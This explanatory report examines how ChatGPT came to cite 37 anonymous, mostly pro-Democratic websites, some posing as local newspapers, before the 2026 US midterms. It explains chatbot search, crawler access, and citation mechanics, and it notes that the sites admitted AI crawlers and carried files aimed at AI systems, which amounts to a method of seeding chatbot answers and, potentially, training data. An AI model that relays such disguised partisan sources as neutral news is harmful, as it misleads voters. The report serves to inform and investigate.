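# The 37 pro-Democratic websites that ChatGPT cited before the 2026 US midterms

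## What was reported, and how a chatbot comes to cite a website

The United States held its midterm elections on 3 November 2026. These elections, held halfway through a president's term, fill every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state and local offices. Seven weeks before the vote, 37 websites went up promoting candidates for these offices, most of them Democrats. Some of the sites looked like local newspapers. By late October, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was linking to the sites as sources in its answers about competitive House races. NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported this on 30 October and could not find out who runs the sites.

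The details of NPR's findings below are second-hand. They come from Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a summary published on an AI news site the day after NPR's story. Smith (2026) also summarized the story on 1 November, in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. The two summaries agree where they overlap, including on the number of sites posing as local news and the wording of one ChatGPT answer. Because both are based on NPR's article, their agreement is evidence only that they copied it accurately.

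### Seven weeks, from registration to election day

All 37 sites were created on 15 September, nearly all within minutes of one another, according to registration data. Articles then appeared in batches through September and October. VisionHeight, the digital security firm that identified the sites, thought the operator might have used AI to fill them because there were so many articles.

VisionHeight identified the sites and grouped them together. The firm, which calls itself Vision Security on its own website, normally looks for the servers and domains that hackers prepare before an attack. Its founders' premise, according to Vision Security's *About Us*, is that attackers build this infrastructure weeks before they use it, so a defender who watches the whole internet can spot it during construction. Such a firm would presumably notice a block of related domains that someone registers on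 one day and then fills with material, whatever their purpose. VisionHeight's report, as Bot Mutiny relays it, shows one of the sites on Google's first page of results in early October, so the firm seems to have had evidence from within about three weeks of the launch. Bot Mutiny gives no date for the report.

VisionHeight treats the 37 as one network. The word is convenient, but nobody has proved that a single sponsor stands behind them.

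On 22 and 23 October, when the sites were a little over five weeks old, NPR ran 37 questions on ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and Google search, and checked the results for links to the network. ChatGPT cited the network in about half of its responses. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't pair the 37 questions with the 37 sites, so the matching numbers may be a coincidence. NPR also read the sites' published content and asked candidates, Democratic campaign groups, OpenAI and Google for comment. Andreas Sjöstedt, a co-founder of the forensics firm Erebus who wasn't involved in VisionHeight's research, also supplied registration data.

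NPR published on 30 October, a Friday. Voters who had not yet cast a ballot had four days in which to hear about it.

### What the 37 sites are

Ten of the 37 websites present themselves as local news outlets, and each promotes a single Democrat in a competitive House race. The example in both retellings is the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which has published only articles about Sean McCann, the Democrat running in Michigan's 4th Congressional District.

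Each of these ten candidates is also the sole subject of a second site, which runs opinion articles urging people to vote for them. Bot Mutiny does not say outright that these opinion sites belong to the 37, but they probably do, since it mentions them while describing the group. If they do, and each candidate has only one, the ten House candidates account for 20 sites, leaving 17. If the opinion sites are not part of the group, 27 are left.

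The other sites promote candidates for a wider range of federal, state and local offices, again mostly Democrats, and also take sides in some nonpartisan contests, such as those for judgeships. Some cover a whole state, but it is unclear how many, or exactly how NPR distinguished them from the sites posing as local papers. For example, the *Wolverine State Report* covers five candidates for city councils in Michigan, and its name suggests a state-level site. ChatGPT cited it every time for those five candidates, yet by NPR's count only two responses cited state-level sites. Either NPR did not ask about each of the five separately, or it counted this site among those posing as local news. In the second case, there are at least ten such lookalikes.

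The breakdown rules out the simplified story that ChatGPT cited 37 fake newspapers as real ones. Bot Mutiny's opening summary comes close to that story when it describes the network as "made to look like local news outlets." Further down, it reports NPR's observation that most of the network is openly partisan and that the sites link to outside material such as the voting records of members of Congress. The second description fits the numbers better, since ten out of 37 is a little over a quarter.

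### From a question to a citation

A chatbot's citation is a link that it attaches to its answer as a source. ChatGPT has offered citations routinely since 31 October 2024, when OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), and since February 2025 people have been able to use the search feature without an account. The links depend on search, but the language model, the program that produces the chatbot's text, can also write an answer without searching. Such an answer is not based on any particular web page.

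The process begins with a web search. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually. A question about who is running for Congress this autumn is likely to trigger a search.

Next, ChatGPT turns the question into search queries, which typically differ from the user's own wording. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query about one drug and a conference. ChatGPT also estimates the user's general location from their internet address and may add the city to a query. If the user has turned on memory, it may add saved personal details as well.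 A voter in Kalamazoo who asks about "my" House race could therefore trigger different searches from a reporter who names the district, and the two might see different sources.

ChatGPT gets some pages by sending its rewritten queries to outside search companies. OpenAI also runs its own crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, so that it can show them in ChatGPT's search results. A site becomes eligible by letting this crawler in and making sure its host does not block the crawler's traffic. When OpenAI launched the search feature, it wrote that "any website or publisher can choose to appear." These conditions do not require a site to show that it is a newsroom or to name its owner.

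That leaves only the ranking to filter sites. OpenAI describes it in general terms, saying that it uses multiple factors meant to help people find relevant and reliable information and guarantees no one placement. A campaign adviser interviewed in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) said that chatbots do traditional search, so a campaign must first show up in ordinary results, and that they refer to local news articles more often than national ones and rarely use articles behind a paywall. If that is right, a free site with a local paper's name has a good chance of being cited. This is one practitioner's observation, though, and "traditional search" cannot simply mean Google here, because the network's sites did not appear on Google's first page in NPR's tests.

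How a model uses search results depends on the setup. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, and its *Web search* describes a basic mode in which the model forwards the user's question straight to the search tool and bases its answer on the top-ranked sources. In more elaborate setups, the model can investigate further. OpenAI's *Web search*, the guide for developers who want to build search into their own products, lists three actions: running a search, opening a page, and searching within a page. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can refine its searches as it reads. The guide covers the developer tool, not ChatGPT itself, but ChatGPT's help page also describes searching, looking at the results and searching again.

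The model can take in only a limited amount of web text. Developers can ask for more or less, and the tool caps the total by default. The answer is therefore based on only some of what the search found, and the search covers only part of the web.

Finally, the model writes the answer, and links to the sources are added. In the developer tool, each citation includes the page's address and title, and in one version it also marks the first and last character of the passage in the answer where the model used the source. The reader sees a clickable link beside a sentence. ChatGPT also has a Sources button, which opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links.

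OpenAI says that inline citations show only the most relevant references and that the full list of pages the model consulted is often longer. A count of citations can therefore miss answers for which the model consulted a page from the network but did not link to it, so NPR's "about half" may understate how often the sites came up in ChatGPT's searches.

A citation shows that the system found a page and connected it with a passage of the answer. It doesn't show that the page is accurate, that the page supports the sentence beside it, or that the answer would have been different without it. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the source and check. The two retellings of the McCann answer show how easily a link can be taken to mean too much. In Bot Mutiny's version, ChatGPT linked to the *Beacon* "as its citation", which reads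 as though the answer had a single source. Smith writes that the sources *included* the *Beacon*, which leaves open that ChatGPT had other, possibly good, grounds for putting McCann first.

### What the model already knew

Retrieval fetches pages when someone asks a question. A language model also carries information from its training, which happens before its release. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The model can then reproduce much of that text's content, but it has no record linking each fact to the page it came from.

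A model's training text stops at a date called its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for one of the company's strongest models, four and a half months before the 37 sites existed. That model could not have learned of the *Kalamazoo Beacon* in training. Bot Mutiny does not name the model that produced the answers NPR collected, so this date alone does not rule out training as the source. But for training to explain the citations, OpenAI would have had to gather the sites' pages, train a model on them and put it into ChatGPT, all within five weeks. Search is a far simpler explanation, and it also accounts for the links.

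Even when a model searches the web, its training affects how it words its queries and which retrieved pages it relies on, and supplies background. McCann had a record as a state legislator, so a model could well have learned something about him long before the *Beacon* went online. An answer about him may combine what the model learned in training with what it found by searching, and the reader cannot tell which is which.

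OpenAI's documentation for website owners lists separate crawlers for search and training. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training. Owners can allow or block each one separately in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, so a newspaper can appear in ChatGPT's search answers while keeping its articles out of training. Another program, ChatGPT-User, visits pages when a user's request requires it, and robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits because a person initiated them.

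If a site admits both crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. NPR reported that the network's sites explicitly admit a long list of AI crawlers. Their articles could therefore end up in the training text of a later model, well after the election they were written for. There is no evidence so far that this has happened.

Any influence the sites had through training would be harder to undo than their influence through search. Search results are fairly easy to correct once somebody has spotted a problem. OpenAI's developer tool lets a customer exclude up to 100 domains by name, enough to cover all 37 sites. When an owner withdraws a site from ChatGPT's search, the change takes about a day, though bare navigational links to the site may remain. Sites can't be excluded by name from a model that has already been trained, and what it has absorbed from a page generally stays there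 until the developer retrains or replaces it.

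## What makes a website fake local news

The *Kalamazoo Beacon* is a fake local news site, not a newspaper, even if all its stories are accurate. Researchers call such sites pink slime, a name that a food industry whistleblower used for the chemically processed scraps that producers mixed into hamburgers. In 2012 another whistleblower applied the name to the work of Journatic, a company that supplied newspapers with cheap local stories. Software produced some of the stories, and freelancers in the Philippines wrote others under invented bylines, covering places such as Chicago's southern suburbs.

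This history comes from *Pink Slime*, a long study by the Tow Center, a research center at Columbia University's journalism school. The center uses "pink slime" to mean digital or print material that "mimics the appearance of local news" but whose main original contribution is partisan content or reputation laundering, roughly flattering coverage that passes for independent reporting. The people behind it do not make their intent, authorship, ownership or funding clear. Clickbait sites fall outside the definition because their owners mainly want to make money.

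### Four tests

The definition bundles several conditions that don't always occur together. A pink slime site in the full sense meets four of them:

1. It has the name and look of a local news outlet.
2. An ordinary reader can't easily find out who pays for it.
3. It carries little or no local reporting of its own.
4. What it does add serves one party, candidate or client.

None of these requires a false statement, and pink slime doesn't read much like fake news in the usual sense. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using *NELA-PS* (Horne and Gruppi, 2024), an archive of 7.9 million pink slime articles from 1,093 outlets. Deleting near-duplicates removed about three quarters of a random sample of 40,000 pink slime articles, but only a tenth of a sample of genuine local news. The remaining pink slime articles averaged about nine sentences,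 against 23 for the genuine ones. On a map of articles by similarity, pink slime formed tight clusters on subjects such as stock prices and crime reports, while fake national news was scattered about as widely as real journalism.

Pink slime of that period was recognizable by its mass production, but this is no longer much use as a test. The archive covers 2021 to 2023, and one company's templates probably dominate it. Shahriar and colleagues also had language models rewrite the articles in a more journalistic style. On a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, their detector's score fell from 89 out of 100 to 48 after GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the articles. Retraining on rewritten articles recovered part of the loss, but much better models were available by the fall of 2026.

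The four conditions separate pink slime from similar websites. An open campaign site is as one-sided as the *Beacon*, but the candidate's name is on it. Writing for chatbots is not by itself a sign of fakery, because campaigns now do it too. The adviser WTOP interviewed said that campaigns are adding FAQ-style pages and expanding brief policy blurbs into detailed positions, and that this language then appears in chatbots' answers.

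A partisan outlet with a known owner may be one-sided without pretending to be anything else. Horne and Gruppi distinguish pink slime networks, which pose as neutral local outlets, from Breitbart and Newsmax, which are national organizations and do not. Restoration News, a smaller site on the right, has mostly covered national stories. A.J. Bauer, a scholar of far-right media, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the site's goal is "to cultivate a right-wing interpretation of the world."

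Other AI sites have local names but rewrite other people's reporting, and they don't promote a candidate or party. Nota News, which had launched sites for two Virginia counties, closed in spring 2026 after reporters asked about copied articles, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026). A local publisher said that several Nota stories were "stolen" versions of his paper's work. The administrator of the *South Florida Standard*, one of some 17 AI-powered sites with the same owner, told reporters that the plan was to build up the site's standing with search engines and sell it, according to Futurism's *Sloperation Down*.

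The condition about money is the hardest to apply, because sites disclose their funding to different degrees. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 1,265 partisan sites of this general kind in the United States, more than the country's 1,213 local daily newspapers. The comparison spread widely, but Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) explains that the count included sites backed by "dark money", meaning money from undisclosed donors, as well as sites that deliberately posed as local news. It also included States Newsroom, a nonprofit that lists everyone who has given it more than $1,000 and has been a Pulitzer Prize finalist. Its deputy director, Andrea Verykoukis, called the characterization wrong. Most of the other sites were near-copies of one another in a single network, so the figure is closer to a count of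 web addresses than of newsrooms.

### The *Kalamazoo Beacon*

The *Beacon* easily qualifies by its name and look. Its description, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities." Kalamazoo is well inland, so the description makes more sense for Michigan's 4th Congressional District, which includes Kalamazoo, Battle Creek and parts of the lakeshore, according to Michigan Public. A real paper usually covers the area where its readers or advertisers are, but the *Beacon*'s coverage area may follow the district's boundaries. The site's source code, the text that a browser turns into a page, also labels its articles as "news articles." A visitor wouldn't normally see that label, but a program reading the page could.

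NPR could not find or reach the people who run the *Beacon*. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns and their allies to tune their message for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. DiResta considers it ethical to disclose the funding, or at least the link between the sites. The test is concealment, so the *Beacon* meets it whoever paid, even if it was a single individual.

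The *Beacon* had published 16 stories when NPR reviewed it, all about Sean McCann, his policy positions and his record as a state legislator. That shows the site is slanted. It is also strong evidence that the site doesn't do local reporting, since a paper that covers only one politician in a city the size of Kalamazoo isn't covering the city. It is unclear from Bot Mutiny's account whether anyone interviewed McCann or a voter for those stories. If someone did, the *Beacon* contains some reporting, but only about McCann.

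The *Beacon* meets all four conditions, but most of the network's other sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as voting records. A site that openly tells people how to vote doesn't pass for a local newspaper, though it may still conceal its sponsor, as an unsigned leaflet does.

The links to voting records are some evidence of the sites' accuracy, because readers can check claims about votes. They are weak evidence against disguise, because a writer can cite every vote correctly while choosing only the votes that help one candidate, and the reader still won't know who chose them. The sites that do pose as local papers drew most of the citations in NPR's test, so counting sites understates their importance.

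### Republican and Democratic versions

The largest pink slime network by far is conservative. Brian Timpone and Bradley Cameron launched more than a thousand sites under the name Metric Media before the 2020 election, and one of the companies behind the network was formerly called Journatic. The sites ran press releases and stories generated automatically from public data, mixed with political advocacy. Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024) traces just over $14 million in payments in 2021 and 2022 from four nonprofits and four political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections. About $7.5 million came from groups backed by the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein.

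The $14 million is closer to the income of a political services firm that also owns a thousand news sites than to the price of the fake newspapers, though it is often taken as the latter. Some of it paid for robocalls, text messages, consulting and research. Nearly $5 million came from the network's own nonprofit, the Metric Media Foundation, which passed grant money on to the network's companies.

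The network sometimes ran its story templates without supervision. In 2020, a nonprofit funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave election offices $350 million in grants. The network published more than 650 stories about the grants, many seemingly designed to suggest that the money had helped Democrats. In Jasper County, South Carolina, the Democratic share of the vote had fallen, and the headline read "After Zuckerberg donations, Democrat support in Jasper rises -3% in 2020 election."

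Democrats had a smaller version by 2022. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* reported that at least 51 sites with names like the *Milwaukee Metro Times* and the *Mecklenburg Herald* had appeared in ten states. They mixed short items on local sports and attractions with political stories that favored Democrats. Their "About Us" pages named a company called Local Report Inc. Six writers from the American Independent, a progressive outlet that the Democratic operative David Brock launched, contributed to most or all of the sites. Its executive editor, Jessica McCreight, called this a "co-publishing agreement" and wouldn't say who had editorial control. She defended the work by saying that misinformation grows where local papers close and that the American Independent was bringing those places fact-based news. Local Report said much the same in an email that no named person signed.

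That defense would be stronger if the sites had done more of their own reporting. A journalist at the Columbus *Ledger-Enquirer* accused one of them of copying his work on Georgia's abortion ban, after which Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor, deleted a post sharing the copy and linked to his original. *Soros-Funded Fake News Site Falsely Identified Abdul El-Sayed as 'Veteran' in Mailer* (Anderson and Goodman, 2026), a story in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, describes a 2026 mailer in newspaper form from the American Independent's Michigan affiliate. It ran a recipe for blueberry streusel coffee cake alongside pro-Democratic articles, one of which called Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee, a veteran, though he never served in the military.

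Courier Newsroom, also Democratic, is a less clear case. Its founder, Tara McGowan, is a Democratic operative, and its known backers include George Soros and Reid Hoffman. Ahead of the midterms, it announced nine new state outlets, for a total of 20, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Dem ‘Fake News’ Op Expands to 9 More States Ahead of Midterms*. CNN anchor Jake Tapper has said Courier is "not an actual newsroom", and his colleague Brian Stelter called it pink slime. McGowan replied that Courier took so much criticism because it moved first, and that left-leaning outlets "that are no different than us" have since joined it.

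This reply addresses the complaint that Courier is unusual, but not the complaint that a page promising Pennsylvania news "by and for the people of Pennsylvania" is part of a national Democratic project. A better defense is that the public knows about McGowan, Soros and Hoffman. Axios counted Courier among the groups that are much more open about their money and motives, and the Tow Center studied it separately, as a test of whether partisan media can also be transparent local journalism. But Courier doesn't have to report its donors to election regulators, and reporters learned from tax filings that one large Democratic group had given it more than $13.5 million. On balance, Courier looks more like a partisan outlet with a known owner than like the *Beacon*.

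The newest Republican sites came from One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and doesn't have to name its donors. In August 2026 Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six of these sites in states with important Senate races. The *Alaska Navigator*, whose motto was "independent news covering the Last Frontier", praised Senator Dan Sullivan. One Nation's name appeared only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site.

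The *Navigator* also looked more established than it was. Its domain was registered on 20 March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January. The source code shows that the operator added the article with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content. On the One Nation site for Georgia, the operator copied an Atlanta television station's story in full but still put a "Read more here" link beneath it.

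By election day, websites that look like local news had ties to both sides of US politics. Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* (2026) counts more than sixty such sites in Ohio that belong to partisan networks. One, the *Buckeye Bulletin*, has ties to a conservative donor club in California. Another, *TiffinOhio*, belongs to a company whose founder worked on Democratic campaigns and whose registered address is an apartment in Chicago. Tow Center researchers could not confirm the identities of the site's four staff reporters.

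Unlike the *Beacon*, which has only McCann, these publications include enough ordinary material for a reader to take the rest for news. Metric Media had public data, Local Report had sports, the Michigan mailer had an item about cake, and *TiffinOhio* consists mostly of stories republished from real newsrooms.

### Acutus and Prism News

Two other sites from 2026 fit the definition poorly. One is *The Wire by Acutus*, which went online on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles by April 2026, with no bylines, editors or named owner. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, ran all of them through an AI detector, which flagged 69% as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested AI use, with a "Generate Story Draft" button and fields for an "AI interviewer." A reporter called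 Michael Chen, who emailed people for comment, was almost certainly software. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the operator published them anyway.

Acutus hides its sponsor and does hardly any reporting, but its name doesn't include a town, and its slant is harder to identify. Johnston judged that more than a third of its articles read like paid advocacy for particular interests, including drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and several Republican Senate campaigns. Those interests resemble a public relations firm's client list, so the Tow Center's phrase "reputation laundering" describes the site better than "partisan" does. It seems fair to call Acutus a fake news outlet that serves clients, but not fake local news.

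Johnston also argued that a super PAC with funding from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, appears to be paying for the site. The president of Novus Public Affairs promoted Acutus articles on Twitter. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC. The findings about automation are solid, but the funding claim is unproven. Nobody has produced a record of a payment, and Johnston wrote "if I'm right." Johnston also has a stake in the dispute, as head of The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*.

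Prism News is nearly the reverse. From May to August 2026, a four-person company in Tel Aviv ran more than 200 AI-written sites, including one for Grand Traverse County in northern Michigan. It credited the articles to about 40 invented reporters, one with a doctorate. Howard reported for a Michigan public radio station that Prism produced no original coverage, in *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news* (2026). Yet the owner was known, and Prism advertised its use of AI. Small "AI" badges beside the bylines linked to an explanation, though similar notices seem to have been missing from its social media accounts. Its articles were also generally nonpartisan, according to Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026).

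A company spokesman, Daniel Koren, told Spin Class that Prism didn't copy articles but collected facts from several sources and wrote new articles from them. Even if that is accurate, the method could do harm. In retelling one of the radio station's stories, Prism named an underage abuse victim whom the station had deliberately left unnamed. Spin Class calls Prism a new flavor of pink slime, but Prism doesn't meet the Tow Center's definition because it had neither a political purpose nor a hidden owner. The distinction matters for the 37 sites because an investigator can't tell from a large volume of machine-written local news whether it has a political purpose.

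### A chatbot as the first reader

A website with no reputation has no readers either, so the operators of earlier networks had to bring their articles to people.

| Operation | Size | How its articles reached people |
|---|---|---|
| Metric Media | more than 1,000 sites | printed papers in the mail, Facebook ads |
| Local Report | 51 sites | Democratic campaigns and parties shared them; no digital ads |
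| Courier Newsroom | 20 states, with the 2026 expansion | more than $9 million in Facebook ads late in the 2024 campaign |
| One Nation | at least 6 sites | $198,900 to $274,640 in ads on Meta's platforms |
| *TiffinOhio* | one of 6 related sites | more than $1 million in Facebook ads from Democratic groups |
| Prism News | more than 200 sites | Facebook pages; very little traffic, by its own account |
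| Acutus | 1 site | four links on Twitter by April 2026 |
| The network of 37 | 37 sites | ChatGPT's citations; no known advertising |

Even with that spending, nobody knows how many people read pink slime, and the Tow Center calls its own understanding of the audience limited. In its main study of readers, which the Columbia Journalism Review describes, ninety people each used an assigned Metric Media site over six days. Many had a good first impression, and their views on trustworthiness were mixed, but they hadn't found the sites on their own. The sites may often have been used more for sharing and linking than for reading. Local Report's stories gave campaigns friendly coverage to share, and One Nation's ads linked to its articles.

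Several facts suggest that whoever built the 37 sites wanted chatbots to direct readers to them. The sites allow AI crawlers by name and carry files meant for AI systems, and Bot Mutiny's account mentions no ads, mailers or social media pages. The lack of filler stories also fits. A person who opens the *Beacon*'s homepage sees 16 stories about one candidate and may well get suspicious, but a chatbot searching for McCann's position on affordability may open only a single article, which doesn't look odd by itself. Cost is unlikely to explain the lack of filler, since AI makes it almost free to produce, but haste might, with seven weeks left before the election. Local Report didn't use ads either, so their absence here may not mean the sites were built for chatbots. It is a good inference, but still an inference, that AI systems were the main audience.

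If it is right, the network was early but not first. Johnston found the same crawler permissions and one of the same kinds of file on Acutus, more than four months before the 37 sites existed. Chatbots had also been treating fake local papers as real since at least 2024. In July of that year, NewsGuard tested ten leading models on stories from a Russian influence operation, and the models repeated the stories about 32% of the time, according to Lawfare. They failed to recognize sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda fronts. In 2026 NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the midterms, and close to half of the answers cited pink slime sites, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. So a site can end up in chatbots' answers even if it wasn't built for them.

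Patrick Warren, who studies disguised media at Clemson University, told NPR that disguised advertising has a long history and that "there's nothing new under the sun." The disguise is old, but chatbots change how the articles reach readers. One Nation had to buy ads to get an audience, and because those ads named it as the payer, Popular Information could trace the sites. A chatbot passes on an article for free to somebody who has just asked about the race, which leaves no ad for a reporter to look up. The reader also doesn't see the rest of the site unless they click, so they might never see a line at the bottom of the page naming the owner, like the *Navigator*'s.

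These sites have also become very cheap and quick to make. The owner of the *South Florida Standard* said he made a fake news site in under 20 minutes with a $10 domain name and some AI tools, Futurism reports. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Spin Class that a network the size of Prism would take "maybe a day" to build.

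## What ties the 37 sites together, and who might run them

Somebody almost certainly set up the 37 sites together, and a single person or group probably runs them. That doesn't establish who paid for them or whether any campaign knew about them. Calling the sites a network makes it easy to confuse these questions, though each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | Public evidence so far |
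|---|---|---|
| The sites were set up together | registration times, certificates, shared servers | strong |
| One party operates them | one hosting account, or one login that publishes on all 37 | good, but indirect |
| One sponsor pays | a contract, an invoice, a bank record or a spending report | none |
| A campaign knew | messages between the campaign and the operator, or site content that only the campaign could have supplied | none |

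### Registration records and certificates

A website's owner rents its domain name, usually by the year, from a company called a registrar. The registrar reports the registration to the registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as .com and records the date and time, which anyone can look up. The public record once included the customer's name and address, but registrars now usually withhold them or substitute the name of a privacy service. The registrar still has account and payment records, which a court can order it to hand over.

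The registration time is useful because the site's operator can't change it. An operator can put any date on an article. One Nation's *Alaska Navigator*, for example, carried an article dated before its domain existed.

Digital certificates can also link sites to one another. A certificate is a small file that lets a browser encrypt its connection to a site and check that it has reached the right domain. The organizations that issue certificates record nearly all of them in public logs. One certificate can cover several domains, but the issuer must first make the applicant prove control over each one, for example by changing the domain's settings. Ansari and Johnson, writing for the security company Infoblox, therefore treat a shared certificate as good evidence of shared control. They also warn of false matches, because domain resellers and companies that speed up the delivery of web pages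 often put their customers' domains on certificates alongside their own.

A TLS certificate doesn't show that a site is honest. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) note in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* that the spread of certificates has helped malicious sites look trustworthy. A browser would treat its connection to the *Kalamazoo Beacon* as secure even if the *Beacon* had no newsroom.

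According to the registry and certificate data that Bot Mutiny describes, all 37 sites date from 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. That is about one domain every 13 seconds, which looks like a bulk order. The data came from VisionHeight and from Andreas Sjöstedt of Erebus. Because registration times are public, Sjöstedt's figures serve more as a check on VisionHeight's than as separate evidence. The check is still useful because VisionHeight sells software that maps connections between domains, servers and certificates, and so has a commercial interest in finding networks.

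It is very unlikely that 36 political sites were registered in the same eight minutes by chance. Two sites with nearly the same registration time may be unrelated, since ABTdomain's *COM Part 26* (2025), part of an automated listing, gives 113,651 new .com names for one day in August 2025, or about 630 in an average eight minutes. But few of those would be political. Suppose that unconnected people registered 500 partisan websites on 15 September, which is surely too many, and that the registrations were spread evenly over the day. About three would fall in any given eight minutes. Registrations probably bunch up in working hours, but not by enough to raise that number to 36.

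It would help to know how VisionHeight chose the sites. If the firm grouped them by content or design and only then looked up the registration times, the eight-minute window is strong independent confirmation that the sites are linked. If it started from a burst of registrations and kept the political sites, the close timing is a product of the method. Even then, coincidence would be a poor explanation for why one burst contained 36 sites promoting mostly Democrats. The method matters more for estimating the size of the network, because a search that starts from one burst would miss any sites the same operator registered on another day. In that case, 37 would be a minimum.

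Bot Mutiny does not make clear whether the remaining site was registered at another hour on 15 September or on an earlier day. An investigator might well start with this site, since a person who registers one domain separately may use a different account or leave more details in the record.

Registering the sites together doesn't quite prove that one party operates them, since a web agency could order 37 domains at once and hand them to several clients. But articles also appeared on the sites in batches, each of the ten House candidates got both a local news site and an opinion site, and every site had the same kind of file for AI systems. NPR concluded that multiple indicators suggest a shared operator, which seems about right. A certificate covering many of the domains would strengthen the case, but it is unclear from Bot Mutiny's account whether the sites shared certificates or merely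 obtained them on the same day.

None of this evidence is about money. One operator can have many paying customers, as Metric Media did. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* reports that even with public payment records, it was difficult to match that network's services to particular transactions. The registration data alone would have shown that Metric Media's sites belonged to one network, but not who was paying it.

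### Whether AI wrote the articles

VisionHeight suggested that the operator may have used AI, based on the number of articles and their appearance in batches. Neither is strong evidence. Ordinary publishing software can release a hundred articles at a set hour, whether people or AI wrote them. The number of articles may not be very large, either. If the *Beacon*'s 16 stories are typical, the 37 sites had published about 590 by the end of October, or 13 a day, and a handful of freelancers could write that many short articles about candidates' policies.

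The 37 sites probably do use AI-written text, because by September 2026 hardly anyone filling dozens of websites in a hurry would have worked without AI. But that reasoning applies to almost any new site of this kind and isn't based on evidence from these 37.

Better tests exist, such as Johnston's detector and code checks of Acutus. Bylines can also be checked. An Austin Chronicle reporter investigated "Esther Howard", a byline on an anonymous news site. The author photo showed a man, and an image search found the same man elsewhere as "Matthew", a participant in a medical trial, and as "Richard", an economist. Howard had no professional profile. No results from either kind of test have been published for the 37 sites.

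Knowing whether people or AI wrote the articles would give some indication of the operator's size, but not its identity. One person could have done all the work using AI. If people wrote the articles, someone hired them, and a former freelancer could talk to a reporter.

### Denials and silence

JoAnna Mendoza, a Democrat in Arizona whom the sites promoted, told NPR that she was not behind them and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's national organization for House races, told NPR by phone that it was not involved.

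Both denials are weak evidence against involvement. A false one would be embarrassing if payment records or emails came out later, but someone who was involved would probably deny it too. Mendoza can speak only for her own campaign, and the committee can't speak for every group that wants Democrats to win the House.

Sean McCann did not respond, and neither did three Democratic super PACs: American Bridge 21st Century, Tomorrow Together and House Majority PAC. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums to support candidates but can't give them the money. Not responding is not evidence of a role. Even a campaign that had never heard of a website would have little to gain from being named in a story about it days before an election. Reporters also had to choose whom to ask, so a group's inclusion here shows only that they thought it was worth contacting.

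Candidates can benefit from things they know nothing about, so who benefits from the sites doesn't reliably show who runs them. *现在，我们甚至要争取AI的选票了* (Oremus, 2026), the Chinese version of an article for the Atlantic, describes a donation page that an outside group, Kitchen Table Values PAC, made with the name and photograph of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas. A note at the bottom disclosed that the money would go to Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado. Google's AI answers recommended the page to people who wanted to donate to Talarico, and at least three of them gave a total of $1,011. Hickenlooper's spokesperson said the senator hadn't known about the page, and his campaign passed the money on to Talarico. The organizer behind the PAC said it sounded like human error.

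That account also relies on a denial, but the denial is believable, and the same could be true of McCann or any of the others. To show that a campaign knew about the 37 sites, a reporter would need something like an email, or one of the campaign's unpublished photographs or policy drafts appearing on a site.

### Possible operators

The most natural guess is that a group allied with the Democrats runs the sites. There are precedents, including the 51 sites with ties to Democratic operatives in 2022. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) reports that candidates cited those sites in their advertising, so that a partisan attack seemed to come from a newspaper. Those campaigns therefore knew about the sites, but no one has reported a campaign citing the *Beacon* or its sister sites.

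Groups allied with Democrats are also interested in chatbots. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organization that encourages people to seek office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots tell voters about them. Haines leads a team that built a system called CampSight. The group discusses this work openly, and nothing connects it to the 37 sites, but it shows that people who work with Democratic candidates were thinking about how to influence chatbots' answers.

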